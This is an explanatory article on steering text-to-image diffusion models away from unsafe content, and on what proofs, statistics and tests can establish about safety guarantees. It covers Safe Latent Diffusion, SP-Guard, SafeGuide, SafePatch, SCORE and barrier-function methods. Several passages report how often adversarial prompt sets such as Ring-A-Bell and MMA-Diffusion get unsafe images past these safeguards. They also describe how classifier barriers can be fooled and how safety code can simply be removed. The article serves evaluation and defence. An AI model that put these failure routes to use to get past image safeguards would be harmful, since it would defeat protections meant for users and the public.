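# Safety guarantees for image generators under adaptive safety control: what proofs, statistics and tests can establish

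## How image generators are steered away from unsafe content

A text-to-image model produces a picture from a written description, the prompt. Many of these models, including the openly available Stable Diffusion family, are diffusion models, which start from random noise and turn it into an image through many small denoising steps. Developers train them on large collections of captioned pictures from the web, and the models learn to draw nudity and violence along with other subjects. The early versions of Stable Diffusion were trained on 2.32 billion English image-caption pairs. The dataset's compilers had marked potentially inappropriate pictures but left them in.

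In *Safe Latent Diffusion*, Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022) measured how often such a model produces unsafe images. They collected 4,703 prompts that real users had written, on themes such as hate, self-harm and sexual content, and generated ten images for each. Two detectors (classifiers that label a finished image safe or unsafe) flagged 39% of the images. Only 1.5% of the prompts contained toxic language, so a list of forbidden words would have blocked very few of them.

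Operators of image generators commonly filter prompts before generation starts, or use a detector to find and withhold unsafe images after generation. When either method blocks a request, the user receives no image. Safety guidance adds a correction during generation that pushes the output away from unsafe content, so the user still receives an image. Adaptive safety control is safety guidance whose strength, timing or target depends on the prompt or on the partly generated image.

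### From prompt to picture

Generation begins with a text encoder, a network that converts the prompt into a list of numbers. The denoising network uses these numbers at every step. Stable Diffusion's text encoder, CLIP, accepts at most 77 tokens (words or fragments of words).

*High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) moved denoising from pixels into a latent space, a compressed representation of the image, because working on pixels directly takes a lot of computation. An encoder network learns to compress pictures into this space, and a decoder network learns to restore them. The usual compression is a factor of eight per side, according to *Ultra-High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2025), so a picture of 512 by 512 pixels becomes a grid of 64 by 64 positions with a few numbers at each.

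To train the denoising network, developers add a known amount of random noise to the latent version of a real picture and have the network predict that noise from the corrupted version and the caption. Training penalises the squared error of the prediction. To generate an image, the software fills a latent grid with random noise. At each step t, the network predicts the noise in the current grid, written zₜ, and the software removes part of that noise. After about 50 steps, the decoder turns the result into pixels.

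The same prediction gives a preview of the final picture at any step. If ᾱₜ stands for the share of signal in the noisy grid (near 0 at the start of generation, near 1 at the end) and ε for the predicted noise, the estimated clean latent is

ẑ₀ = (zₜ − √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε) / √ᾱₜ

Han and Lee (2026), in *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning*, use this preview to look for unsafe content while the image is still forming. Newer models work differently. Stable Diffusion 3, for example, uses a transformer instead of the older convolutional network and predicts a velocity (the direction in which the latent should move) instead of noise. Han and Lee apply the same kind of correction to the velocity, so the description below also applies to these models with small changes.

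Whether a generated image is unsafe depends on both the prompt and the starting noise. *No Safe Dose* (2026) reports an experiment that generated 16 images from each of 256 test prompts, changing only the random seed that determines the noise. For 57% of the prompts no image was unsafe, for 2% every image was, and for the remaining 40% some seeds gave unsafe images and others did not. Some of the prompts in the 57% may still be able to produce unsafe images, because a prompt that does so once in a hundred attempts on average would produce none in 16 attempts about 85% of the time.

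### Guidance toward a prompt and away from a concept

A denoising network that simply follows its caption tends to produce pictures that match the prompt loosely. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, found a simple way to tighten the match. During training they randomly dropped the caption from some examples, so that one network learned to predict noise both with a description and without one. At generation time the software asks for both predictions and exaggerates the difference between them:

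ε_guided = ε(zₜ) + s · [ε(zₜ, c) − ε(zₜ)]

Here ε(zₜ) is the prediction without a prompt, ε(zₜ, c) is the prediction with prompt c, and s is the guidance scale. At s = 1 the formula returns the ordinary prompted prediction. Larger values strengthen the prompt's effect on the image. Ho and Salimans write the same rule as (1 + w) times the prompted prediction minus w times the unprompted one, where s = 1 + w. A high scale makes images from the same prompt more alike.

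Safety guidance reuses this arithmetic with the sign reversed. The software asks for one more prediction, ε(zₜ, u), in which u is a text describing what should not appear. The difference between that prediction and the unprompted one is the unsafe direction, and the software subtracts a multiple of it:

ε_safe = ε(zₜ) + s · [ε(zₜ, c) − ε(zₜ) − μₜ · (ε(zₜ, u) − ε(zₜ))]

The factor μₜ is the strength of the correction at step t. When μₜ = 0, the formula reduces to ordinary guidance. For example, if the unprompted prediction for one number in the latent grid is 0.10, the prompted one 0.30 and the unsafe one 0.25, ordinary guidance with s = 5 gives 1.10. A weak correction of μₜ = 0.2 lowers that to 0.95, while μₜ = 1 lowers it to 0.35 and cancels most of the prompt's effect at that point.

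Schramowski and colleagues introduced this method as Safe Latent Diffusion. Their text u is a list of twenty terms that starts with hate, harassment and violence. The method needs no retraining or external classifier because it uses what the model has already learned about those terms. The correction is therefore only as good as the model's association between the terms and the pictures people object to.

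Recomputing the unsafe direction at every step, from the current latent, also matters. *No Safe Dose* reports a test of a cruder method on the paper's own generator, which removed a single fixed direction from the text input. That direction was the difference between the average encoded text of 400 unsafe prompts and that of 400 safe ones. The unsafe rate, the share of generated images labelled unsafe, was 15.6% before the removal and 16.8% after, while removing a random direction of the same size gave 15.4%. In that model, at least, no single direction in the encoded text accounted for the unsafe images.

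### Why one strength does not suit every prompt

Safe Latent Diffusion has four presets, from Weak to Max. Each fixes several settings, including a capped multiplier, a threshold that decides which parts of the latent grid are corrected, and a warm-up period of up to 15 steps without correction. Schramowski and colleagues measured unsafe rates of 29%, 19%, 13% and 9% for the four presets, against 39% without guidance. They estimated the detectors' false-alarm rate at roughly 9% too, so many of the images still flagged under Max were probably harmless.

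Results with other prompts and detectors are less reassuring. In *SP-Guard*, Yu and Moon (2025) ran the presets on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and averaged the verdicts of four detectors. They used the same collection of user prompts and Ring-A-Bell, a set of prompts built by an attack algorithm to elicit unsafe images. They measured image quality on harmless captions using the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower when quality is better.

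| Setting | Unsafe rate, user prompts | Unsafe rate, Ring-A-Bell | FID, harmless captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety guidance | 25.2% | 78.5% | 19.4 |
| Weak | 19.5% | 74.7% | 20.7 |
| Medium | 15.3% | 68.0% | 22.5 |
| Strong | 11.6% | 52.7% | 25.8 |
| Max | 10.0% | 33.8% | 33.9 |

Each increase in strength makes images from harmful prompts safer but lowers the quality of images from harmless ones. An operator who has to choose one strength for all users will over-correct a request for a landscape and under-correct a hostile prompt. Even at Max, the setting that most degrades harmless images, a third of the Ring-A-Bell images are still unsafe.

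How much safety guidance degrades image quality is debatable. In the original measurements by Schramowski and colleagues, FID rose only from 14.4 without guidance to 18.8 with the Max preset. They also showed people pairs of images, and around 63% of judgements rated the guided image equal or better in quality, with hardly any difference among the presets. Ties counted in favour of guidance, so this is weak evidence that people preferred the guided images, but it does suggest that FID overstates the loss of quality a viewer would notice.

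Weak correction only partly explains the failures. Yu and Moon found that at the higher presets the correction spread over the whole image, including backgrounds and objects unrelated to the unsafe content, and could produce a different image that was just as unsafe. They also point out that the multiplier in Safe Latent Diffusion grows as the prompted and unsafe predictions move apart, although the correction should be strongest where the two agree. *Decoupled Safety Control* (2026) similarly argues that when harmful and harmless meaning are mixed in the same partly formed image, one fixed description of "unsafe" can make the correction too weak, or so broad that it spoils the rest of the image.

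### What an adaptive controller can vary

The most obvious thing to vary is the strength of the correction. Yu and Moon's method estimates how dangerous a prompt is during the first ten steps of generation. It compares the direction in which the prompt pulls the image with the directions of several unsafe concepts, then scales the later correction by the result. Safe Latent Diffusion already varies the strength on a small scale, since its multiplier depends on the current predictions at each point of the grid, but it uses the same preset for every prompt.

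Researchers disagree about when to apply the correction. Schramowski and colleagues recommend a few warm-up steps first, because a strong correction at the very start can change the whole composition before there is anything to correct. Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety-Guided Flow* that the correction must be strong during a critical window early in generation and should then fade to zero. Yu and Moon take an intermediate approach. They wait for ten of the 50 steps, correct strongly, and then reduce the strength. They reason that the prompt mainly shapes the early part of the process and the later steps fill in detail.

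A controller can also choose which region of the image to correct. *SafeCtrl* (2025) locates the unsafe content and then suppresses it there, and Yu and Moon restrict their correction to the 10% of latent values where the unsafe signal is largest. Finally, a controller can choose which category of harm to target. Safe Latent Diffusion uses a twenty-term list that combines hatred, nudity and weapons into a single direction. In *When Safety Collides*, Xiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) object that averaging over categories in this way ignores conflicts between them, and they adapt the direction of the correction as well as its strength.

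### SafeGuide and its claim of a guarantee

*SafeGuide*, a 2026 paper, combines the first two of these adjustments to address the dilemma in the table above. Existing methods apply the same fixed schedule to every input, although prompts differ in how risky they are and in when unsafe content emerges. According to the abstract, these methods "overshoot on benign prompts" and "undershoot on malicious prompts".

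SafeGuide's remedy is a bell-shaped schedule, in which the correction starts low, rises to a peak and falls again. Such a curve is easy to control because a few numbers describe it. For a Gaussian curve, these are the step at which it peaks, its height and its width. A harmless prompt can then get a low, nearly flat curve, and a dangerous prompt can get a tall one placed at the steps where the unsafe content would take shape.

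A policy network, a small model that maps its inputs to a decision, sets the timing and strength. It learns through reinforcement learning. The policy makes a choice, the generator produces an image, a scoring rule assigns a reward, and training adjusts the policy so that choices with high rewards become more likely. The scoring rule therefore determines what the policy learns. Han and Lee publish the full scoring rule for a closely related method. Their policy picks a strength between 0 and 1 at every fifth step. It earns reward when the estimated unsafe score falls, and loses reward for intervening and for moving the image away from its original course. At the end, it earns further reward for an attractive image that matches the prompt and loses reward for any unsafe content a detector still finds.

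Training of this type improves the expected reward, which is the average over the prompts and noise samples used in training. *SafeGuide* describes its version as "risk-aware", which in reinforcement learning usually means giving bad outcomes extra weight. This may well make failures rarer, but it does not by itself put a limit on how often they happen with prompts unlike those in training. The policy can also pick up a detector's mistakes through the reward.

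According to the abstract, experiments show that SafeGuide outperforms existing guidance-based safety methods and separates safety from image quality. The abstract ends with a stronger claim, that diffusion models can achieve "robust safety guarantees without sacrificing generation quality". It mentions no theorem and no bound on the probability of an unsafe image, so the only support it gives for the word "guarantees" is experimental.

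SafeGuide was a workshop poster at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major machine learning conference, not a main-conference paper. The workshop, *Principled Design for Trustworthy AI*, was held in Rio de Janeiro on 27 April and lists SafeGuide as number 51 of 124 posters. Reviewing was double-blind, and accepted papers are non-archival, meaning they do not enter the permanent proceedings. Such workshops exist for early results, so it would be unfair to judge a poster by the standard of a finished theory. Still, the call for papers lists "formal verification methods and safety guarantees" among its topics, so readers at the workshop had reason to take "guarantee" in its technical sense.

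A better schedule can lower the unsafe rate on a benchmark, and nothing in the abstract gives reason to doubt that SafeGuide's does. But a guarantee has to cover images nobody has generated yet, from prompts nobody has tried. What would have to be shown, for which prompts and under which definition of "unsafe", to support the conclusion of "robust safety guarantees"?

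## What a safety guarantee has to state

Nobody can check a claim of "robust safety guarantees" until the people making it specify which images count as unsafe, which inputs the claim covers, where the randomness comes from, what an attacker can do, how often the system may fail, and how much confidence the evidence gives in that failure rate. If one of these is missing, two people can accept the same claim and expect different things from the system.

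### The parts of a complete claim

Let x be the prompt, z the random noise that generation starts from, and G(x, z) the image generated with the safety control on. The unsafe set U consists of all images that count as unsafe. The system fails when G(x, z) is in U.

Writing down U is difficult. Meng, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Safety Tax*, note that the meaning of "unsafe" varies with context and culture, and then settle on eight categories, from hate to nudity. Their tests replace the categories with two detectors and count an image as unsafe if either one flags it. One of the two, NudeNet, looks only for exposed genitalia, breasts and buttocks. A detector can label thousands of images cheaply, but a bound on flagged images is not yet a bound on unsafe ones. The two are related by

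P(unsafe) ≤ P(flagged) + P(unsafe but not flagged)

so someone also has to limit what the detector misses.

The allowed inputs might be every text the encoder accepts, only English prompts, or only prompts that pass a filter. If a service lets users upload a picture or change the guidance scale, the picture and the scale are inputs too.

The source of randomness matters because a probability over z assumes that nobody picks z. This holds when the service draws a fresh random seed for each request, but not when users can enter their own. Even with fresh seeds, users can retry a prompt. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of giving an unsafe image, a thousand attempts have a 63% chance of giving at least one.

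Meng and colleagues assume an attacker who can send prompts to an online service but has no access to the model itself. This assumption is reasonable for a commercial service, but not for a model that people run on their own computers, where anyone can delete the safety correction from the code.

The bound, ε, is the highest failure probability the claim allows, and it needs a unit, such as one image or one request for four images. A statistical bound also needs a confidence level, because it is calculated from a sample that may be unrepresentative. "At most 0.1%, with 95% confidence" means that the method gives too low a bound at most one time in twenty, not that 95% of prompts are safe. A mathematical proof has no sampling error, but it holds only under its assumptions.

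Here is an invented claim with all six parts. With 95% confidence, at most 0.1% of images would look unsafe to two out of three trained reviewers when prompts are drawn at random from last month's requests to one service, users cannot choose the seeds, and attackers can only type prompts.

### Four statements of different strength

Claims about safe generation mostly come down to one of four statements.

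| Name | What it states |
|---|---|
| Total exclusion | For every allowed x and every z, G(x, z) is outside U |
| Per-prompt bound | For every allowed x, the probability over z that G(x, z) is in U is at most ε |
| Average-risk guarantee | With x drawn from a stated distribution of prompts and z at random, the probability that G(x, z) is in U is at most ε |
| Test count | n tests produced k unsafe images |

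Total exclusion and the per-prompt bound are both worst-case guarantees once someone has proved them, because they hold for every allowed prompt.

Total exclusion implies the per-prompt bound with ε = 0. On a computer, a small enough per-prompt bound also implies total exclusion. If the software draws its noise from one of 2³² equally likely seeds, every failure probability is a multiple of 1/2³², so a per-prompt bound below 1/2³² means that no seed produces a failure.

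The per-prompt bound implies the average-risk guarantee for any distribution over the allowed prompts, since an average of numbers that are all at most ε is itself at most ε. The average-risk guarantee does not imply the per-prompt bound. Suppose a service receives 1,000 different prompts equally often, and its generator always produces an unsafe image for one of them and never for the others. The average risk is 0.1%, so the service meets an average-risk guarantee of 0.1%, but anyone who knows the bad prompt gets an unsafe image on the first attempt. A second generator with a 0.1% risk on each prompt has the same average risk, but a user would need about a thousand attempts on average to get an unsafe image.

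An evaluator could easily miss the difference, because 300 prompts drawn at random from the first service have a 74% chance of not including the bad one. The guarantee also depends on what users ask. If the bad prompt spreads on a forum and grows to 5% of requests, the average risk rises from 0.1% to 5% with no change to the generator.

A bound on average risk still limits how common high-risk prompts are, but it doesn't limit the risk of the worst prompt. If the average risk is at most ε, the share of requests whose prompt has a risk of t or more is at most ε/t. With ε = 0.1%, prompts that fail at least one time in ten can make up at most 1% of requests.

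A test count describes images that already exist, and it implies none of the other three statements. It can refute total exclusion, because a single confirmed unsafe image from an allowed prompt disproves it. The per-prompt and average bounds make a large k improbable but do not fix k in advance. To get from a count to an average-risk guarantee, the tester has to draw prompts at random from the distribution the guarantee covers, label the images reliably and compute a confidence interval. This is a range built to contain the true rate in a stated share of repeated tests.

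### What "robust" means in control engineering

Control engineers call a guarantee robust when a proof shows that the controller keeps the system within safe limits despite every disturbance up to a stated size. The proof starts from an equation for how the system behaves. Suppose a heating controller halves the deviation d from the target temperature every minute, while draughts and sunshine add a disturbance w:

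d(next) = 0.5 · d + w, with w between −1 and 1 degree

If the deviation d starts at 2 degrees or less, it never exceeds 2 degrees, because half of 2 plus 1 is 2. If someone leaves a door open and w reaches 1.5, the proof is still correct but no longer applies to that room, and d can reach 2.5 degrees.

For an image generator, the equation would describe the denoising steps, including the safety correction, and the prompt and the noise would be the disturbances. Barrier-function proofs, which show that a system cannot leave a safe region, have this form. Machine learning papers more often call a system robust based on a count of how often it did well when testers varied or attacked its inputs.

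### Guaranteed safe AI

In 2024 Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a similar approach for AI in general, called guaranteed safe AI. It has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces an auditable proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes in this approach both systems that are certain to meet their specification and systems that meet it with a guaranteed probability, so bounds with an ε above zero also qualify.

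For an image generator, the world model would contain the network's weights, the distribution of the noise and the prompts that users can send. Much of this model can be exact, because the generator is software and its developer has every number in it. This is an advantage over systems such as self-driving cars. The specification would consist of U and ε.

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) raises the main objection, that mathematical proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the world. His example is the spacecraft that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a verification tool to rule out certain failures caused by bugs in the onboard software, but they had no proof that the landing would succeed, or even that a defective transistor would not stop the computer. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the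 total risk of a Mars mission to programming failures, so even perfect code would leave about 80% of the risk in place.

He also points out that an authentic photograph can mislead when someone presents it out of context, which makes misinformation hard to define precisely enough for a proof. A set of images such as U cannot express this kind of harm, because the same picture can be harmless in one use and harmful in another. Nudity and gore are easier to define from the picture alone.

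In a comment published with the essay, a reader replies that Dickson attacks a stronger claim than his opponents made. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), which Dickson also criticises, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro give examples such as computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials and DNA synthesisers that cannot make certain pathogens. These properties are much narrower than "causes no harm". Supporters add that engineers can design new systems to be verifiable, so they need not prove things about existing ones.

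Both sides have a point. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026), on AI-written software, argues that a proof cannot certify that a formal description of the world is complete, because the description is itself a model. Writing the description down does expose assumptions and narrow the gap between the model and the world. Certification becomes possible only where people explicitly limit both what they want and the part of the world they are talking about. A fixed generator with a fixed list of prompts and a precise definition of nudity comes close to meeting that condition, while "safe images for the public" does not.

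A formal model can also be internally consistent and still describe the wrong situation. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026) had five language models write formal descriptions of simple games with known rules. Of 135 descriptions, 134 passed a strict check for internal consistency, but only 28 exactly matched the reference version. Some of the others may be usable, because the comparison can penalise harmless differences in the level of detail.

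Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency funds a research programme along these lines. In the May 2026 revision of the programme's thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann expects that as machines take over the search for proofs, trust will depend mainly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit carefully. For an image generator, the definition of U needs the most careful audit. The programme had also hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind verified "gatekeepers", but Ammann now considers timely international consensus on this less likely.

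### What the evidence in three papers supports

Yu and Moon also use the word "guarantee" for an experimental result, as SafeGuide does. They write that SP-Guard, which scales its correction to the danger it estimates in each prompt, "guarantees safe image generation". Taken literally, this means that SP-Guard never lets an unsafe image through, which their own measurements contradict. With SP-Guard on, the unsafe rate was 11.2% for user prompts and, for three sets of hostile prompts, 25.5% (Ring-A-Bell), 15.1% (UnlearnDiff) and 48.6% (MMA-Diffusion). Some of the images counted as unsafe may be false alarms, but false alarms are unlikely to explain the whole rate for MMA-Diffusion. Safe Latent Diffusion, an older method, had a lower unsafe rate on three of the four sets at its Max preset.

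SP-Guard treats any negative danger score as zero when it scales the correction. A prompt that scores zero or below therefore gets no correction, and the user receives whatever unguarded Stable Diffusion would have drawn. A stronger claim, such as a per-prompt bound, would have to show that such prompts rarely lead to unsafe images, and Yu and Moon offer no argument for that. Their safety evidence is a test result, the average of four detectors' rates. The tests do show that SP-Guard comes close to the Max preset on safety while damaging harmless images much less (an FID of 20.8 against 33.9).

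Meng and colleagues make their claim about attacks. Their method, SafePatch, adds a second network whose output corrects the noise prediction at every step. They trained it on unsafe prompts paired with safe pictures that keep everything else the prompt asked for. They conclude that it "maintains robust safety guarantees under adversarial prompt manipulation", on the basis of tests with two published attacks:

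| Prompts | No defence | Safe Latent Diffusion | SafePatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| User prompts | 27% | 12% | 7% |
| SneakyPrompt attack | 55% | 3% | 9% |
| Ring-A-Bell, violence | 96% | 70% | 24% |
| Ring-A-Bell, nudity | 81% | 82% | 6% |

These are large improvements, although Safe Latent Diffusion did better against SneakyPrompt. Meng and colleagues also inspected the SneakyPrompt images by hand and judged none of them unsafe, which suggests that the detectors overstate the rate for that attack, and they advise caution with the absolute figures for this reason. But zero unsafe images from one attack is still only a test result, and a rate of 24% from another gives little support for calling this a "guarantee". SafePatch's training doesn't provide a bound either, because it minimises the average error over the training examples.

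A test count also needs a clear sample size. For one of their nudity tests, Meng and colleagues describe 50 prompts with 20 images each, which makes 1,000 images, but they give the total as 2,000.

The SCORE paper presents theorems and experiments for a method that retrains a diffusion model to erase a concept. During training, a classifier called the discriminator is trained to detect from the image whether the concept was present, and the generator is trained to make it fail. The paper concludes that once training has converged, no classifier can reliably recover the concept. The argument uses mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Let C record whether the prompt contains the concept. The paper is right that if the mutual information between C and the image is zero, the two are statistically independent and no classifier can do better than guessing.

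It is hard to show that a trained model achieves independence. The proof treats the training loss as an upper bound on the mutual information, but under the standard inequality, the information a discriminator extracts is a lower bound. A discriminator that extracts nothing may be too weak to detect the information that remains. The paper also estimates that the method needs roughly d/δ² training samples, where d measures the flexibility of the discriminator and δ is the permitted distance from independence. With d at one million and δ at 0.01, the method needs ten billion samples. Training runs for 8,000 steps, so each step would have to process more than a million images.

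A further theorem, which extends the result to several concepts, is false as stated. According to the theorem, an image that reveals nothing about each concept separately also reveals nothing about them jointly. Suppose two concepts each appear in half of all prompts, independently, and the generator makes the background red exactly when a prompt contains one concept but not the other. The background then reveals nothing about either concept alone, but it does reveal whether the prompt contained exactly one of them.

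Even perfect independence would not keep unsafe images out. A generator that drew nudity in 10% of its images whatever the prompt would satisfy it. What independence within δ does give is

P(unsafe, concept requested) ≤ P(unsafe, concept not requested) + δ

where each term is the unsafe rate among prompts of that kind. If someone proved this for a particular trained model and also bounded the rate for ordinary prompts, the result would be an average-risk guarantee. It would not cover each prompt separately.

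The experiments with SCORE show only how often the tested attacks succeeded. Attack prompts worked 2.3% of the time against SCORE, compared with 18.5% and 25.7% against two earlier erasure methods. According to the paper, very unusual paraphrases may still bring back traces of an erased concept. Its theorems describe the end point of ideal training, so a worst-case guarantee would need a proof about the trained network and the denoising steps it actually carries out.

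## Proofs about the generation process

*Provably Safe Generative Sampling with Constricting Barrier Functions* (Gadginmath, Allibhoy and Pasqualetti, 2026) comes close to proving a worst-case guarantee of this kind. It adds a correction to each generation step and proves that the finished image always lies in a set the operator chose beforehand. The proof covers every noise draw and assumes nothing about the network or the prompt, so it holds for hostile prompts too. The method therefore excludes unsafe images entirely, provided the operator can describe the unsafe set in the form the proof needs.

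### A tube that narrows to the safe set

The operator first chooses a function h that assigns a number to every possible image x. Images with h(x) ≥ 0 count as safe and all others as unsafe. Control engineers call h a barrier function. They use such functions to keep robots away from obstacles by calculating how fast h is falling and correcting the robot's course before h drops below zero.

An image generator starts outside the safe set, because random noise almost never meets a condition meant for finished pictures. Forcing the noise into the safe set at the first step would override the model before it had settled anything about the picture. Gadginmath and colleagues therefore add an allowance ε(t) that starts large and shrinks to nothing:

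h̃(x, t) = h(x) + ε(t)

Time t runs backwards, from T for pure noise to 0 for the finished image. At time T, the allowance must be at least the amount by which the noise misses the safe set. It must never grow during generation, and it must reach zero at t = 0. A linear decrease to zero meets these conditions. At any moment, the images with h̃ ≥ 0 form a region around the safe set, and this region shrinks until only the safe set remains.

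For a step of length Δt, the corrected image has to satisfy

h̃(next) ≥ (1 − αΔt) · h̃(now)

where α is a positive constant and αΔt is at most 1. In words, the safety margin h̃ may shrink by at most a fixed fraction per step.

The proof is by induction over the steps. The margin is nonnegative at the start because the allowance covers the whole shortfall. If the margin is nonnegative before a step, the condition keeps it nonnegative afterwards. It is therefore nonnegative at the end, when the allowance is zero, so h(x) ≥ 0 and the finished image is safe.

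This works for every noise draw because the software draws the noise first, stores it in memory, and then calculates the correction. A heating controller cannot do that because it cannot measure a draught before it arrives. A controller that uses only the current state cannot in general guarantee that a noisy system stays inside the tube.

Many corrections would satisfy the condition, and the software picks the smallest by solving a quadratic program, which minimises the squared size of the correction subject to a linear constraint. With a single constraint, the solution is a simple formula. If the model's own step already satisfies the condition, the correction is zero. Otherwise, the software moves the image in the direction that increases h fastest, just far enough to satisfy the condition.

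### An example with one pixel

Let x be the brightness of one pixel, and call the pixel safe if x is at most 0.5, so h(x) = 0.5 − x. If the noise starts at x = 2.5, h is −2, so the allowance starts at 2 and falls over four steps to 1.5, 1, 0.5 and 0. The upper edge of the tube is 0.5 plus the allowance. With αΔt = 0.5, the margin may shrink by at most half in each step.

| Step | Edge of tube after step | Highest x allowed | x without correction | Correction | x after step |
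|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.00 | 1.80 | none | 1.80 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.40 | 1.60 | −0.20 | 1.40 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | none | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.70 | −0.25 | 0.45 |

After the first step the pixel is 0.2 inside the tube, so it must still be at least 0.1 inside after the second. The highest value allowed is therefore 1.4, not 1.5. The final brightness, 0.45, is in the safe set.

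If the last noise draw had pushed the pixel to 5, the correction would have been −4.55 and the pixel would still have ended at 0.45. Gaussian noise is unbounded, so the correction can be arbitrarily large, and the theorem guarantees that the result is safe but not that it looks natural.

### From the theorem to the software

The barrier in this example is a straight line. When h is curved, there is usually no formula for the smallest correction that meets the exact condition. Gadginmath and colleagues' software replaces h with its tangent at the current point and solves that easier problem, so it enforces an approximation of the condition that the theorem covers.

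In the image experiments, the resulting error always makes the software overestimate how safe the next value will be. Each pixel has to match a reference value x* within a tolerance e, and the barrier is essentially e − (x − x*)². This curve bends downwards, so its tangent lies above it.

If x* = 0 and e = 0.01, the pixel has to end between −0.1 and 0.1. Suppose the pixel is at 0.5 before the last step and has no margin left. Under the tangent approximation, a move of −0.24 is enough, but it leaves the pixel at 0.26, well outside the safe set. From 0.2, the approximation gives a move of −0.075, and the pixel lands at 0.125, just outside. The error in h is the square of the move, so it shrinks quickly as steps get shorter.

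Gadginmath and colleagues acknowledge that they have no bound on the accumulated error, which depends on the trained network. They expect the spare margin to absorb it, and in their experiments every final sample met its constraint. But once the margin is negative, the condition only requires the shortfall to shrink by the fraction αΔt per step, which is at most 0.5% with their settings. An operator who wants certainty can calculate h for the finished image and discard it if it fails.

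The paper's second theorem, on image quality, bounds the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, between the corrected images and the model's own. As stated, it is false when the sampler adds noise. Suppose the correction moves every pixel value above 0.5 to exactly 0.5. A corrected pixel has a positive chance of being exactly 0.5, while under the model's smooth distribution the chance of any exact value is zero. The divergence is therefore infinite, but the theorem gives a finite bound. The safety theorem does not depend on this result, but evidence that the corrections do little damage to image quality has to come from experiments.

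### What the experiments constrained

Gadginmath and colleagues report that 100% of their samples satisfied the constraints. None of these constraints had anything to do with harmful content.

In one experiment, a diffusion model generated ten-second trajectories of the Lorenz system, a set of three equations with chaotic behaviour. The barrier required the average squared deviation from the equations to be at most 0.001. The starting noise exceeded this limit by about 16, so the tube had to narrow by a factor of more than 10,000. Without correction, the model generated trajectories that had the familiar butterfly shape but were wrong solutions.

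The image experiments used a model that generates bedrooms of 256 by 256 pixels and works directly on the pixels. One constraint required a patch of 50 by 70 pixels to reproduce a given picture of a window, with a separate barrier for each pixel in the patch. Another required the lower third of the image to be dark or brown. A third accepted either of two windows but no mixture of them, which showed that the safe set can consist of separate pieces. Outside the patch, the corrected images scored about 90% as high as uncorrected ones on a diversity measure calculated on 500 images.

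In the robot experiment, a model planned the path of an arm pushing a T-shaped block, and the barrier limited how jerky the path could be. Over 100 episodes, uncorrected plans broke the limit an average of 14 times per episode, while corrected plans never did. The arm did equally well at its task with corrected plans, but the correction raised planning time from 47 to 63 milliseconds.

These results show that an operator can impose hard constraints on an existing model without retraining it. In every case, though, h was a short formula applied directly to the numbers the model generates. A barrier against nudity or violence would need a different kind of h.

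### When the barrier is a classifier

In preliminary experiments, Gadginmath and colleagues used neural network classifiers as h, as well as scores from CLIP, a network that measures how well a picture matches a text. This failed several times because the classifier classified an unsafe sample as safe with high confidence, so the condition already held and the correction stayed at zero.

The theorem held in these cases, since it guarantees h(x) ≥ 0 and h(x) was above zero. Gadginmath and colleagues state in their paper that the certificate applies to the set h describes, whether or not that set matches what people mean by safe.

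### From latent space to pixels

Another difficulty is that some models, including Stable Diffusion, denoise in latent space, so the software corrects the latent while people judge the decoded picture. The operator can still define the barrier on the decoded picture as h(D(z)), where z is the latent and D is the decoder, and calculate through the decoder how a change in z affects h. Gadginmath and colleagues tried this on Stable Diffusion v1.5, using a prompt for a rustic bedroom and the same window patch. Something distinct appeared in the right place, but it was blurred, had the wrong colours and merged into its surroundings.

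They blame the decoder because several latents can decode to nearly the same picture and the decoder adds small errors of its own. They conclude that a guarantee in latent space does not fully carry over to the image. This explanation fits poorly with their theorem. If h(D(z)) ≥ 0 for the final latent, the decoded picture D(z) is in the safe set by definition, whatever the decoder is like. A patch that visibly differs from the reference means that the software never met this condition.

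This has two likely causes. The decoder is a deep network, so replacing h(D(z)) with its tangent is a much cruder approximation than it was for a simple quadratic. The constraint may also have been impossible to meet. A patch of 50 by 70 pixels contains 10,500 colour values, while the part of the latent grid beneath it holds only about 220 numbers, so perhaps no latent decodes to that exact window. The software can correct each pixel separately when the model works on pixels, but changing one latent number affects many pixels at once.

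A looser constraint, such as a low score from a nudity detector, might be easier to satisfy through the decoder than one that requires an exact copy of a window, but nobody has proved this. Safe Latent Diffusion and SP-Guard both correct latents. A theorem about pixels does not cover such methods until someone shows that the software can meet the condition through the decoder.

### Safe Denoiser: an exact formula with estimated terms

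Some methods start from a formula that would exclude unsafe images if every term in it were known. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Free Safe Denoisers for Safe Use of Diffusion Models*, derive theirs from a fact about averages. A noisy image could have come from many different clean pictures, and a well-trained denoiser predicts their average, weighted by how likely each one is. Let p be the probability that the noisy image came from an unsafe picture. Then

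average of all = (1 − p) · average of safe + p · average of unsafe

Solving for the safe average gives

average of safe = average of all + β* · (average of all − average of unsafe), where β* = p / (1 − p)

If p is 0.2 and, for one pixel, the safe pictures average 0.2 and the unsafe ones 0.9, then the overall average is 0.34 and β* is 0.25. The formula gives 0.34 + 0.25 · (0.34 − 0.9) = 0.2, which is the average of the safe pictures.

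A sampler that used the exact safe average at every step would draw from the training distribution with all unsafe pictures removed, apart from the error of taking finite steps. The formula also gives a theoretical reason for adaptive control, because the right strength is close to zero for a noisy image that is almost certainly harmless and grows without limit as the image becomes certain to be unsafe.

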